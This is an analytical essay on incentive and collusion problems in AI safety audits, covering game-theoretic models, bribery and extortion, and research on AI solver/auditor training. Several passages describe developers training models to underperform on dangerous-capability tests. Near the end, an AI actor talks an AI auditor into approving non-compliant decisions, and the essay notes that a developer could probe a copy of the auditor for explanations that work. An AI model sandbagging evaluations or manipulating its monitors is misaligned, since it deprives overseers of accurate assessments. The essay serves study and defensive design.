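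A common reward is supposed to make the developer want the auditor to succeed. Suppose both sides receive a reward that they keep unless the verdict is found to be wrong, and that 30% of missed flaws are later discovered. The developer in the invented release knows about a serious flaw. If it shows the auditor the flaw, it keeps the reward but loses a release worth $100m. If it hides the flaw, it gets the release and has a 30% chance of losing the reward. The developer does better by showing the flaw only if its reward exceeds $333m.

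If the developer could repair the flaw for $5m and then release the model, a reward of $17m would be enough. A common reward should therefore encourage developers to reveal flaws that are cheap to repair, but not flaws that would stop a release. When missed flaws are rarely discovered later, a common reward also gives the auditor and the developer a shared interest in agreeing to pass the model.

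### Rewards for candour

A developer that finds a flaw before the auditor does may keep quiet and hope that no audit finds it. In the inspection game, silence costs the developer $4m on average, because there is a 25% chance of an audit, an 80% chance that the audit finds the flaw, and a $20m penalty if it does. If the repair costs $3m, the developer will disclose the flaw only when the penalty for disclosing it is below $1m.

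But a developer could exploit such a light penalty. If it deliberately skipped the $4m of testing, then confessed and paid the $1m penalty, it would be $3m better off than if it had complied. The regulator can prevent this by making the developer complete the testing as well as pay the penalty. Accidental flaws call for more leniency than deliberate violations, since the developer gained nothing from causing them, but it may be hard to tell whether a flaw was accidental.

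Legal protection works much like a lighter penalty. It could also attract developers to voluntary schemes such as the one under California's SB 813. Its value depends on how much the developer fears a lawsuit. If courts rarely hold AI developers liable, the protection won't persuade many of them to reveal an embarrassing flaw.

### An experiment with two language models

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) set rewards jointly for two AI models, a solver that answers programming problems and an auditor that looks for mistakes. They prove a version of the inspection game's result, that a heavier penalty for the solver reduces how often the auditor checks but not how often the solver misbehaves. They also show that the two models won't reliably settle into the equilibrium, and therefore adjust the rewards during training.

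The researchers used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a fairly small programming model, as both solver and auditor. The solver either wrote Python code or declined to answer. The auditor then read the code and either wrote one test to expose a bug or declined to. The researchers ran the code against reference tests to check whether it was correct, and gave each result a value.

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Correct code, and the auditor raises no false alarm | 1.0 |
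| Wrong code that the auditor catches | 0.5 |
| The solver declines to answer | 0.1 |
| Correct code that the auditor flags by mistake | −0.3 |
| Wrong code that the auditor misses | −1.0 |

These values describe what the researchers wanted and differ from the rewards used to train the models. After each of 80 rounds of training, a control program chose one of eight sets of rewards for the next round. It favoured sets that had produced good results but kept trying the others. For comparison, the researchers trained two pairs of models with fixed rewards and one solver without a trained auditor.

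On problems held back from training, the solver's share of wrong answers fell from 62% to 29% with the changing rewards, but ended at 60% to 62% in the three comparison runs. Much of the improvement came from the solver learning to decline problems it would probably have got wrong. The auditor, however, caught fewer bugs.

The results were more mixed on 400 problems from another collection, LiveCodeBench. With changing rewards, the solver gave wrong answers to 57% of them, compared with 84% for the pair with a fixed reward for being right. But it declined to answer so often that it solved fewer problems overall, and it did worse than the original model on the researchers' own scale.

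Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they trained each version only once because they had limited computing power. Programming also provides unusually clear feedback because anyone can run the code, whereas an auditor has no such test for judging whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

The reward for declining to answer resembles a reward for candour, because the solver gains by admitting that it doesn't know. In another run, the researchers trained a solver alone with a positive reward for declining, and it ended up declining almost everything. A regulator that rewarded disclosure too generously might similarly receive hundreds of trivial admissions from developers, which would make the serious ones hard to find.

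The experiment suggests that good rewards are hard to choose in advance. A regulator could learn from that but couldn't copy the method, because it can't try eight penalty schemes on the same developer within a few weeks. Companies also know the rules and can lobby to change them, which the models in the experiment could not do.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a way to stop an auditor from keeping quiet about mistakes. A judge would review every answer that the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. If the judge found a mistake that the auditor had missed, both the auditor and the solver could receive a penalty. The proposal combines a common penalty, instead of a common reward, with back-checks like those used in Gujarat. The researchers haven't fully worked out how the auditor and the solver would behave under it.

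### Making developers compete on safety

A pass mark gives a developer no reason to do better than the minimum. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes an auction to change this. Each developer submits a model, and the regulator rejects any below a minimum standard. The regulator pairs the rest at random, and the more compliant model in each pair wins a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. This is an "all-pay" auction, because developers who lose can't recover what they spent on safety.

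Suppose developers value the premium at anywhere from nothing to $10m, with every value equally likely, and all of them enter. A developer that values it at $6m does best by spending $1.8m more than the minimum standard requires. One that values it at $10m does best by spending an extra $5m. Without the premium, neither would spend anything extra.

Bornstein and colleagues proved that every participating developer will exceed the minimum. They then simulated 100,000 contests between two developers and confirmed that a developer earned less if it departed from the predicted bid. In their calculations, the auction raised compliance by about 20% and participation by up to 15% compared with a minimum standard alone. No actual companies took part, and the figures depend on assumptions about how much developers value approval and the premium.

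The proof also assumes that the regulator can measure compliance accurately and express it as a single number. Bornstein and colleagues cite the Future of Life Institute's safety scores as evidence that this is practical. Those scores average experts' assessments of things like safeguards and preparation for extreme risks, but many of the assessments are judgement calls that a payer could influence.

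The auction might even make the auditor's conflict of interest worse. A developer comfortably above a pass mark gains little from a lenient auditor, but in an auction, a slightly generous score could win the same developer a premium worth millions. The regulator would need to protect the auditor's independence at least as carefully as before.

### Keeping the test questions secret

Developers in such a contest would also want to know exactly what the auditor measures, so they could spend their money on that and neglect everything else. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how an evaluator can prevent this by withholding its tests.

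Suppose ten kinds of safety weakness matter equally and the evaluator has tests for only four. If the evaluator publishes the four, a developer that cares only about its score will work on those. If the evaluator keeps its list secret and draws one test at random, a developer that thinks any of the ten might come up does best by improving the model in all ten areas, including the six that the evaluator couldn't have tested.

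Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tests can always produce the best result for society when the evaluator doesn't know every task that matters. They also prove that random, secret tests can do so if the developer's beliefs about what might be tested match what matters to society. The guarantee weakens as those beliefs move further from what matters to society. If the developer correctly guesses that the evaluator has only the usual four tests, secrecy achieves very little.

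Secrets also leak as the evaluator uses them. A score based on 16 tasks is much less noisy than one based on a single task, but the developer learns about the evaluator's habits 16 times as fast. Fresh questions on the same topics don't solve this, because the developer can still learn which topics come up. The evaluator has to keep finding and testing areas it previously neglected, for example by studying failures that users report.

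Truong and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulation. They used the results of 48 AI systems on 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, to build a set of tasks that drew on eight skills. The simulated evaluator could test only four of the skills. When the developer knew about all eight and had enough practice tasks, secret tests, unlike published ones, brought it close to the best possible result. Over 200 rounds of testing, the developer gradually specialised in what the evaluator measured, unless the evaluator kept broadening its tests. The questions and the AI systems' results were real, but the developer was a formula that always maximised its expected score.

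The proof covers tests on which a higher score is better for both the developer and society. On tests for dangerous abilities, a developer may want its model to seem less capable than it is. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to prepare the model for a particular test, but the developer can still train it to hold back on anything that looks dangerous.

Secrecy also makes the results harder for outsiders to check, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge, and it depends on the auditor keeping the secret. An auditor hoping for another contract could give a developer much the same advantage as OpenAI had with FrontierMath just by mentioning which areas to prepare.

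## When auditor and developer gain by colluding

The reward schemes described so far assume that the auditor and the developer each pursue their own interests. But the two could collude, with the developer giving the auditor money or favours for a more lenient report. A scheme that works when they act separately may fail when they act together. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have documented such collusion in AI evaluation, so the figures below describe an incentive to collude, not anything a known evaluator has done.

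### Tirole's model

The economist Jean Tirole published the standard model of collusion in 1986. In it, a principal wants some work done, an agent does it, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. In an AI audit, the principal would be the regulator or audit fund, the agent would be the developer, and the supervisor would be the auditor.

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) gives an early example, in which a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. A production engineer inspects a sample and tells the owner how many were faulty. If the owner can see every payment among the three, she can easily get an honest report. She pays the engineer a fixed salary, so he has no reason to lie, and pays the worker less for each faulty part.

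Secret payments spoil this arrangement. Suppose each reported fault costs the worker $10. The worker can offer the engineer $5 for each fault the engineer leaves out, and both gain. Tirole shows that if the engineer can always understate the faults and the owner has no other information about quality, the engineer's reports are worthless and the owner shouldn't hire him.

The 1986 model gives the supervisor less freedom. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee 2009) explains that the agent in this model is either productive or unproductive, and the owner can't see which. The owner has to offer productive agents a bonus, or they would pretend to be unproductive and put in less effort. Sometimes the supervisor finds proof that the agent is productive, which lets the owner withhold the bonus. The supervisor can suppress this proof but can't fake it. A supervisor on a fixed salary will suppress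 it for a share of the bonus.

The owner can prevent this by paying the supervisor for the proof. Let *d* be what the agent gains if the supervisor hides the evidence, and let *a* be what the supervisor loses by hiding it, before any bribe. The supervisor won't accept less than *a* and the agent won't pay more than *d*, so they can agree on a bribe only if *d* is larger than *a*. The scheme is therefore collusion-proof if

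*a* ≥ *d*.

The cost of deterring bribes depends on how the supervisor feels about risk. If the agent's bonus is $10,000, the supervisor's reward for proof has to be $10,000 too. A supervisor who finds proof one year in four will collect an average of $2,500 a year in rewards, so the owner can cut the supervisor's salary by that much. If the supervisor cares only about average income, deterring collusion costs the owner nothing. But a supervisor who dislikes unpredictable pay will want extra money to accept it. The owner may then prefer to offer the agent a smaller bonus, which leaves less to bribe with but also gives the agent less reason to work hard.

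### What counts in the joint account

Equivalently, the pair's combined income must be at least as high when they report the evidence as when they hide it. Mookherjee describes the two as behaving like a single player. Money that passes between them cancels out, so only gains and losses from outside the pair affect whether collusion pays.

Suppose a developer promises its auditor a $10m bounty for every serious flaw reported. This is a weaker incentive for honesty than it looks, because although the auditor loses $10m by hiding a flaw, the developer saves the same $10m and can add it to a bribe.

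| Payment of $10m | Extra loss to the auditor from hiding a flaw | Extra gain to the developer | Effect on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays the auditor for reporting the flaw | $10m | $10m | None |
| Regulator pays the auditor for reporting the flaw | $10m | None | Favours reporting by $10m |
| Regulator fines the developer when the auditor reports the flaw | None | $10m | Favours hiding by $10m |
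| Regulator fines the auditor if a hidden flaw comes to light | Up to $10m | None | Favours reporting by up to $10m |
| Regulator fines the developer if a hidden flaw comes to light | None | Minus up to $10m | Favours reporting by up to $10m |

A fine for a reported flaw makes collusion more tempting, because the auditor and developer can avoid it by keeping quiet. In the inspection game, the developer paid a $20m penalty for a violation and the auditor earned a $2m bounty for catching it. Hiding a violation the auditor has caught therefore leaves the two of them $18m better off in total. The regulator could remove that gain by raising the bounty to $20m, but this would give the auditor a large financial stake in finding violations.

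The fines in the last two rows have the same effect on the auditor and developer as a pair. If the regulator fines only the auditor, the developer can offer a larger bribe to cover the fine. A fine on the developer alone leaves it with less to gain from colluding, so it offers a smaller bribe. The two fines differ in whether the fined party can pay.

### The price of deterrence in the invented release

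In the invented release, the accuracy pay just large enough to buy careful work used the quadratic scoring rule with a scale of $7.1m. Suppose the auditor finds a serious flaw that is certain to come out eventually. If it reports a 2.2% chance of a flaw, as it would after a clean audit, it loses about $6.8m in accuracy pay and the developer gains $100m. Any bribe between those two amounts leaves both better off. If they split the net gain equally, the bribe is about $53m.

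Hiding the flaw stays profitable for the pair unless the scale is at least about $104m, nearly 15 times what careful work requires. The bribe a developer can afford grows with the value of the release, while the cost of a careful audit does not. If the release were worth $1bn, the scale would have to be over $1bn.

Collusion is much less attractive when the developer can repair the flaw. If the repair costs $5m and causes no delay, the developer gains only $5m by hiding the flaw, and the original $7.1m scale already deters a bribe. The risk of collusion is greatest for flaws that would stop a release or delay it for months.

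The scale of the reward also has to grow when flaws stay hidden. Suppose only 30% of flaws come to light, and the payer asks the auditor to forecast the chance that one will be revealed. An honest auditor that has found a flaw states 30%, while an auditor hiding the flaw states about 0.7%. The squared difference between those forecasts is only 0.086, so the scale has to be almost $1.2bn. A fine on the developer would be smaller, but like the common reward it would have to exceed $333m.

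In theory, the $104m scale deters collusion cheaply. A careful auditor would lose about $2m per audit on average through honest mistakes, so a payment of about $2.5m for a perfect forecast would cover both the losses and the work. This resembles Tirole's case of a supervisor who doesn't mind risk. But in the 2% of audits where a careful auditor misses a flaw, it would owe almost $100m. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors, who typically have far less capital than developers or insurers, may face liability out of proportion to their fees. The threat of such a loss won't stop an auditor too small to pay it from colluding, and it may well keep careful firms from doing audits.

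Planted flaws don't prevent collusion either if the developer helped insert them, because it can tell the auditor to report those and keep quiet about the rest. The auditor then collects its bonuses, the developer gets to release its system, and the auditor's record looks excellent to the fund.

### Paying the auditor not to look

In the examples so far, the auditor and developer make their deal after the auditor has found something. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a deal made in advance, in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring.

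Under the $7.1m scale, a bribe of just over $43,000 would be enough to make collusion worthwhile for the auditor. An auditor that skips the work and states 2.2% anyway loses about $543,000 in accuracy pay on average, but saves the $500,000 cost of the audit. The developer would gain $8m on average, even without knowing whether its model had a serious flaw, because a careful audit would have found one 8% of the time.

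The payer set the reward scale just high enough to make careful work profitable, so the auditor was almost indifferent and a small bribe is enough to get the audit skipped. Deterring this deal requires a scale of about $111m, slightly more than the $104m that deters hiding a known flaw, because the auditor and developer also save the cost of the audit.

Bac and Kucuksenel find that the principal can ignore this sort of collusion when supervision is cheap and likely to produce information. The invented release nearly meets those conditions. Half a million dollars is small beside a $100m release, so a payer who had already made it unprofitable to hide findings would have little more to do.

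In practice, a deal not to look for flaws may be harder to detect than a deal to hide them. An auditor that buries a flaw it found may leave a test record, an email or a colleague who remembers, but if nobody ran the test, there is no finding to leak. The auditor and developer could also get much the same result without an explicit bribe, by agreeing on a narrow scope for the audit.

### When both are paid for being right

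A shared reward for accuracy is meant to make the developer want a good audit, but it also gives the developer and auditor a joint interest in which question the auditor answers. Suppose a fund pays both of them by the quadratic rule, with a $7.1m scale, and lets them propose the question. If yes and no are equally likely, each can expect to lose about $1.8m even with an honest forecast. If one answer is 99% likely, the expected loss is about $70,000. They will therefore prefer to forecast something they already know, such as whether the model will pass a routine test that it passed last month.

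A vague question can be just as safe. If the verdict is that the safeguards are "adequate for the intended use", almost any later failure can be blamed on unintended use. The developer and the auditor know the most about the system, and both earn more if everybody accepts that explanation.

The auditor and the developer also share an interest in the record used to judge whether they were right. Suppose a flaw costs $5m to repair, and a fund pays each of them $17m but takes the money back if a missed flaw comes to light. If 30% of hidden flaws come to light, hiding this one costs the pair $10.2m on average, which is more than the cost of repairing it.

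But suppose they can keep two thirds of those incidents off the record. The developer might log an incident as a customer's mistake, and the auditor might agree when the fund asks for its opinion. The chance of exposure falls to 10% and the expected loss to $3.4m, so they do better by hiding the flaw. Under a common reward for a shared verdict, neither party wants the incident on the record, whereas an auditor that had publicly warned about the flaw would want it recorded because it would prove the warning right.

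A larger reward isn't enough on its own. Doubling it would make hiding the flaw unprofitable again if the chance of exposure is 10%, but it would also double what the auditor and developer could gain by concealing each incident. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the verdict has to choose the question and keep the record.

### Evidence that can be hidden and evidence that can be invented

The damage from collusion depends partly on what the auditor can fake. Economists call evidence "hard" if the supervisor can conceal but not invent it, and "soft" if the supervisor can say anything. Collusion made the engineer's count of faulty parts worthless because the count was soft. In Tirole's 1986 model, the proof of productivity was hard, so the owner could still use it by paying enough for it.

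Two people can sometimes easily forge evidence that one of them would struggle to forge alone. Khalil, Lawarree and Yun (2010) study this case in *Bribery versus extortion*, and an earlier draft, *Bribery vs. extortion* (2008), illustrates it with the blood test after a car accident. A police officer can lose a blood sample that shows alcohol, but can't easily produce a clean one from the same driver. If the driver helps, the officer can easily swap the samples.

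Much of the evidence in an AI audit is probably of this mixed kind.

| Evidence | What the auditor can do alone | What it can do with the developer's help |
|---|---|---|
| A trick that defeats a safety filter and that others can repeat | Hide it | Hide it while the developer quietly blocks the trick |
| Logs from the company's own monitoring | Leave them out | Invent or alter them |
| Records of the auditor's own tests | Hide or invent them | Invent them more convincingly |
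| A judgement that safeguards are adequate | Reach any conclusion | Reach any conclusion, with documents to support it |

If nobody can fake the evidence, even a supervisor who always sides with the agent has some use, because the supervisor will produce any proof that helps the agent. Mookherjee calls this the supervisor's "advocacy" role. A regulator could therefore demand proof of safety, and treat its absence as a bad sign, instead of waiting for the auditor to volunteer proof of danger. That could work for a claim that monitoring ran all month, provided that neither party could alter the logs. It would work less well for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the evidence is mostly failed attempts to find the ability, and an auditor and developer who didn't try very hard can produce the same evidence.

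Tirole also points out that a supervisor with soft evidence becomes useful again if the owner can observe a result related to the true quality and pay the supervisor based on it. Paying AI auditors for accuracy does this, but only for flaws that are later discovered.

### Bribery and extortion

A regulator could try to outbid a developer with $100m at stake by paying the auditor $100m for every serious flaw it reports. But an auditor that could invent a flaw could then threaten a developer whose model was sound. The developer would lose $100m from a false alarm, so it might pay nearly that much to avoid one.

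Khalil and colleagues define bribery as a supervisor taking money for a false report that helps the agent, and extortion as a supervisor getting money by threatening a false report that harms the agent. If the agent refuses to pay and the supervisor carries out the threat, they call this framing. Both parties gain from a bribe, whereas the supervisor gains from extortion at the agent's expense.

Requiring flaws to be reproducible would stop an auditor from inventing them, but the auditor could still hide evidence that favors the developer. Suppose a regulator gives a developer a $10m tax credit if the auditor finds proof that the developer did all the required safety work. Sometimes the developer has done the work but the evidence is inconclusive. The auditor can't fake proof alone, but it can with the developer's help, and they can then share the $10m.

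The regulator could stop this by paying the auditor $10m for an "inconclusive" report. But then an auditor with genuine proof can suppress it, call the evidence inconclusive and collect the $10m. A developer that did everything right would have to give the auditor its whole tax credit to get it to report the proof.

| Regulator's approach | Developer keeps if there is proof | Developer keeps if evidence is inconclusive |
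|---|---|---|
| Auditor is incorruptible | $10m | Nothing |
| Pay the auditor $10m for "inconclusive" | Nothing, after extortion | Nothing |
| Give the developer the credit in both cases | $10m | $10m |
| Tolerate bribes, which the two split equally | $10m | $5m |

In the last three rows, the regulator also pays the auditor $10m for proof that the developer skipped the work, so the auditor and developer have no reason to hide that proof. The third approach stops both bribery and extortion, but it discards much of what the auditor learns, since a developer that skipped the work and wasn't caught gets the full credit. The fourth preserves some of the difference between developers that did the work and those that skipped it. A developer with real proof of the work keeps all the credit, while one without it has to give half to the auditor as a bribe, which works as a kind of fine.

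The main result in Khalil and colleagues is that allowing some bribery can be cheaper than stopping it, but allowing extortion is never worthwhile. Extortion takes money from agents who did what the principal wanted, which makes them less willing to do it again. The result depends on the supervisor having some bargaining power, because if the agent could get the false report for almost nothing, the bribe would no longer work as a fine.

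This model doesn't justify tolerating bribes in AI audits. In the model, a bribe costs the principal money and weakens the agent's incentive to work, but the false report does no further harm. In an AI audit, a false report could allow the release of a dangerous system. The model's warning about extortion applies better to AI audits, because a regulator that responds to the risk of bribery with ever larger rewards for bad news will eventually enable auditors to threaten developers with bad reports.

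Accuracy pay is safer than a bounty in this respect, at least when someone tests the auditor's warnings. On the $104m scale, an auditor that invented a flaw and reported it with certainty would expect to lose about $100m.

Khalil and colleagues also find that extortion is less of a problem when the agent has better alternatives. A developer that can release a model without an audit, as most still can, doesn't have to give in to an auditor's threats. Developers would find it much harder to refuse a compulsory audit by a single assigned auditor, so rules that stop them from seeking out lenient auditors would also need to give them a way to appeal.

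### Jobs, access and goodwill

Tirole models side payments as money for simplicity, but expects most to take other forms. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a French accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly, where foremen mostly sided with their workers and gave managers unreliable information. He also argues that long relationships make collusion easier to sustain, which may explain why some organisations rely on outside consultants or regularly rotate their officials.

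His model assumes that the two parties can enforce their secret deal. No court would make a developer pay a promised bribe, so in practice the auditor has to trust the developer to pay. Tacit collusion solves this problem without any discussion. The auditor goes easy on the developer because it expects to be invited back, and the developer keeps inviting it because past audits have gone well. Neither has to propose anything improper or even think of the arrangement as a deal.

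Access works well as a bribe because it can be worth far more to the evaluator than it costs the developer. Suppose another invitation to evaluate is worth $6m to the evaluator and costs the developer $1m in staff time and computing. Giving it in return for a favorable report leaves the two $5m better off in total, whereas a $6m cash bribe only moves money from one to the other.

Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assembly member who worked on the state's new auditor laws, on what evaluators have told her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She asked what they were avoiding saying. The account is second-hand and names no evaluator, and "careful" might only mean polite. Still, evaluators who were tacitly colluding with developers would say something similar.

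A job offer raises a different problem because it benefits an employee rather than the evaluator as an organisation. Suppose a developer offers one of the evaluator's staff a job worth an extra $2m over several years. If that person hides a flaw, the evaluator may lose $6.8m in accuracy pay, but the employee loses perhaps a $50,000 bonus. Whether collusion is profitable now depends on the combined gains and losses of the developer and the employee, which exclude the evaluator's loss. Even a $104m penalty on the evaluator does little to deter the employee unless the evaluator watches its staff closely.

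The AI Evaluator Forum asks, in its AEF-1 standard, whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this question misses job offers, recent employment and past consulting. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

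Bak-Coleman gives the example of a person who worked on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic and was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No". That answer was literally correct, and he cites METR's own disclosures for the talks, so METR doesn't seem to have kept them secret. He also mentions someone who left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI, and a former OpenAI consultant who co-wrote a Transluce report covering one of OpenAI's models.

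These are conflicts of interest, and Bak-Coleman calls such evaluations captured, but his examples don't show that anyone changed a finding in return for a job or an invitation. A former employee may also know where to look for problems, and may have left because of them.

Goodwill can build up across a field as well. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces staff and money moving among AI companies, charities whose donors have invested in those companies, and the evaluators that the charities fund. A METR board member, for example, was a founding adviser to Transluce. People in such a network may judge one another leniently without expecting anything specific in return. They may also be the obvious candidates to repeat one another's audits, which would make a back-check less independent than it looks.

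Mother Jones found it telling that OpenAI and its four assessors described their November pilots as "collaborations". The word alone proves little, since an evaluator would see almost nothing without the developer's cooperation. But both sides of a collaboration would like to keep the relationship pleasant.

Nobody has documented collusion in AI evaluation, but that is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Both parties would want to keep a deal quiet, and a tacit one might leave nothing to find. AI evaluators also don't seem to face anything like New York's undercover checks on garages.

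### AI auditors that give way

Developers and evaluators increasingly use AI systems to check other AI systems. An AI auditor has no career to protect and can't spend a bribe, but the system it is checking may still be able to persuade it to give a favorable report.

Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a simulation of this with 150 cases. In each, an AI "actor" had to justify a decision about a purchase, an exception to access rules or the disclosures in a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and weaknesses. The actor always had some evidence, but not enough to satisfy the policy. An AI auditor gave a private first verdict. In most versions, the actor could then reply, and the auditor then gave its final verdict.

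In one case, a model had met its overall target for release but did poorly for some small-business customers. Under the policy, this mattered unless the company had disclosed it or had an approved fix. The auditor noticed the gap. The actor conceded the point but, without offering new evidence, argued that the company could certify the model with a disclosure and do more testing later.

The auditor gave way to this sort of argument 12% of the time, changing a suspicious verdict to "compliant" or "compliant with caveats". When the instructions reminded it to stay independent and not to accept confidence or polish in place of evidence, the figure fell to 4%. In the 25 cases where the actor couldn't reply, the auditor never approved a decision it should have rejected.

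The last result is suggestive, but 25 cases aren't many. An auditor with a 12% chance of error in each case would still get all 25 right about 4% of the time. Every case deserved to fail, so the simulation can't show how often a developer's reply would have corrected an unfair verdict, even though developers sometimes have good answers to an auditor's objections.

Strange Loop Canon compares this to the way companies capture human auditors. The comparison only partly holds, because the AI auditor gained nothing by changing its assessment. It mistakenly treated an admitted gap as a caveat, and then took the caveat as grounds for approval. This is better for the developer than a bribe, since it gets the favourable verdict without paying for it.

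The failures that remained after the reminder were all in the model-card cases, especially where the auditor had the raw evidence and the actor could read the auditor's full reasoning. The actor could then target its reply to the point the auditor had left open. A real developer might do better by practising. If it had a copy of the auditing model, and each new explanation independently had a 12% chance of working, it could try 20 in private and have a 92% chance of finding at least one that worked.

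## Ways to make collusion harder

In the invented release, Tirole's condition for deterring bribes requires a reward scale nearly 15 times as large as careful work does. A regulator may be able to spend less by making secret deals harder to reach or keep. Economists and legislators have proposed several ways to do this, but many suit a large market of strangers better than a field where a few dozen evaluators repeatedly work with the same few developers.

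### Calling in a second auditor

In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée (1993) modelled a company whose internal auditor may collude with the manager. The owner can also send an external auditor, who costs more but doesn't collude. The owner doesn't have to send one every time, because the risk of a visit makes hiding evidence less attractive.

Suppose a regulator sends a second auditor to repeat some of the audits that ended in a pass, before the model is released. The second auditor also finds 80% of flaws. If it finds a flaw that the first auditor hid, the developer loses the release, worth $100m, and pays a fine. Collusion is unprofitable if the fine exceeds $525m when the regulator repeats a fifth of these audits, $150m when it repeats half, and $25m when it repeats them all. The regulator needed to check far fewer audits to deter idleness, about one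 in 12, because an idle auditor saves only $0.5m.

Repeating every passed audit costs less than $0.5m per release, which is small compared with the $100m at stake. But it is hard to find a second auditor who won't also collude. A developer that has paid one auditor $53m still has $47m to offer another. In a small field, the two auditors may collude even without a bribe, because they may expect to check each other's work again.

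The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the regulator order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". The regulator could order a licensed IVO to do the assessment or order the developer to obtain one. The bill doesn't require a different IVO to do the work, so a developer told to obtain an assessment might go back to the firm whose report was in doubt. The regulator could close this gap by naming a different IVO in its order.

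### Secret instructions and fake bribes

In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), David Rahman considers an owner who can't see whether a monitor is watching a worker. If the worker never shirks, a monitor who always reports "working" is always right, even without watching. The owner therefore secretly tells the worker to shirk now and then, and pays the monitor for reporting it.

Like planting flaws, secretly ordering a developer to create a lapse gives the auditor a reason to look, but it does little against collusion because the developer can reveal the order. Suppose a regulator secretly orders a developer to switch off a safeguard for a week and pays the auditor a bonus for noticing. To keep the developer quiet, it also pays the developer whenever the auditor misses the lapse. The two can then skip the audit and collect the larger payment every time. If the auditor's bonus is larger,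 the developer tips off the auditor, and if the developer's payment is larger, the auditor agrees to miss the lapse.

A regulator could instead test whether the auditor takes bribes. Suppose real developers offer a bribe in one release out of 100, and the regulator stages a fake offer in five others. Any offer the auditor receives then has a five in six chance of being a test. If an auditor that accepts a fake bribe loses a licence worth $21m, a bribe has to exceed $105m to be worth taking, which is more than the whole release is worth. A few tests can therefore be a strong deterrent, provided that real offers are rare.

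Police have used a similar method to catch people who offer bribes. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, describe a New York operation in which officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to pay for approval of poor work. An undercover AI evaluator would have trouble going unrecognized in a field where so many people know each other. Fake offers also can't catch tacit collusion, in which nobody makes an offer.

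### Rewards of unknown size

Ortner and Chassang propose keeping the developer from knowing how large a bribe it needs to offer. Suppose a wrongdoer will lose $100 if the auditor reports it, and the auditor earns a fixed $50 for reporting. The wrongdoer can pay the auditor $50, or a few cents more, to stay silent and avoid losing the other $50.

Now suppose the regulator draws the reward evenly from between $0 and $100 and tells only the auditor. A bribe of *b* dollars works with probability *b*/100 and saves the wrongdoer 100 − *b* dollars when it does. The expected saving is

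*b*(100 − *b*)/100,

which is largest when *b* is $50. The best bribe is therefore the same as before but works only half the time. The wrongdoer's expected loss rises from $50 to $75, although the average reward is still $50.

The regulator can also use the uncertainty to save money. Suppose breaking the rule gains the wrongdoer $50, so an expected loss of $50 is enough to deter it. A fixed reward would have to be $50, but the regulator could instead offer $50 to half the auditors and nothing to the rest, for an average of $25. A low bribe would then fail half the time, and a bribe large enough to always work would use up the whole gain. The best possible spread of rewards lowers the average to about $15. Ortner and Chassang show that the saving is more than half whenever the penalty is at least twice the gain from breaking the rule.

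Random rewards can backfire if the developer already has to guess at something else, such as how much the auditor dislikes taking bribes. Suppose this dislike is equivalent to losing between $0 and $100, and strong dislikes are more common than weak ones, so that the chance of a dislike below *x* dollars is (*x*/100)². With a fixed reward of $50, the developer's best offer is about $83, which works 11% of the time and leaves an expected loss of $98. If rewards are instead drawn at random from between $0 and $100, a few scrupulous auditors draw rewards low enough that they will accept a bribe. The developer's best offer then falls to $75 and works 14% of the time, and the expected loss falls to $96.50.

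Ortner and Chassang prove that making the reward somewhat random always helps if the best bribe under a fixed reward is no more than half of the potential loss. Nobody knows whether this condition holds for AI evaluators, many of whom may have strong scruples.

A regulator would struggle to find out by experiment which rewards work best. Counting reported violations isn't enough, because the number could fall either because there were fewer violations or because more bribes succeeded. Ortner and Chassang suggest comparing auditors with different rewards at the same time, then moving money towards the reward levels at which auditors report more violations. This is sensible for a tax office with thousands of inspectors, but a few dozen AI audits a year would give mostly noise.

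They also suggest varying how closely the regulator checks each auditor, instead of how much it pays them. Honest auditors would then all earn the same, and none could easily prove to a developer that the regulator wasn't checking its work. This seems the most practical version for AI.

### Secret numbers for both sides

Stapenhurst and Clausen (2026) point out in *Turning Bribes into Lemons* that the scheme in *Making Corruption Harder* works by deterring the violation. If incriminating evidence can turn up anyway, the wrongdoer always does better by offering at least a small bribe, and the bribe sometimes works. This is a serious weakness for AI audits, because a careful developer can still produce a flawed model.

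Their alternative uses secret random numbers. Suppose a hotel developer stands to make £10m unless an auditor reveals evidence of environmental damage. The regulator privately gives each of them a random number between 0 and 1. If the auditor reveals the evidence, both numbers become public, and anyone whose number is at least twice the other's wins £10.1m. Each side wins a quarter of the time, so the regulator pays £5.05m on average, compared with £10.1m if it simply offered the auditor that sum for the evidence.

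Suppose the two consider hiding the evidence and splitting the £10m equally. Someone with the highest possible number has a half chance of winning the prize. That chance is worth £5.05m on average, so they refuse the £5m. By the same calculation, anyone with a number above about 0.99 also refuses. Among those still willing to deal, the highest number is now about 0.99, and anyone who has it knows that the other side's number is no higher. They too have a half chance of winning, so they refuse. The reasoning repeats until nobody accepts.

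A third party able to enforce secret deals could defeat this simple version, so the full scheme also draws the required margin of victory at random. Stapenhurst and Clausen prove that blocking every such deal costs at least about half the profit when two people have to agree. This cost falls in proportion to the number of people who have to agree, to a quarter of the profit for four.

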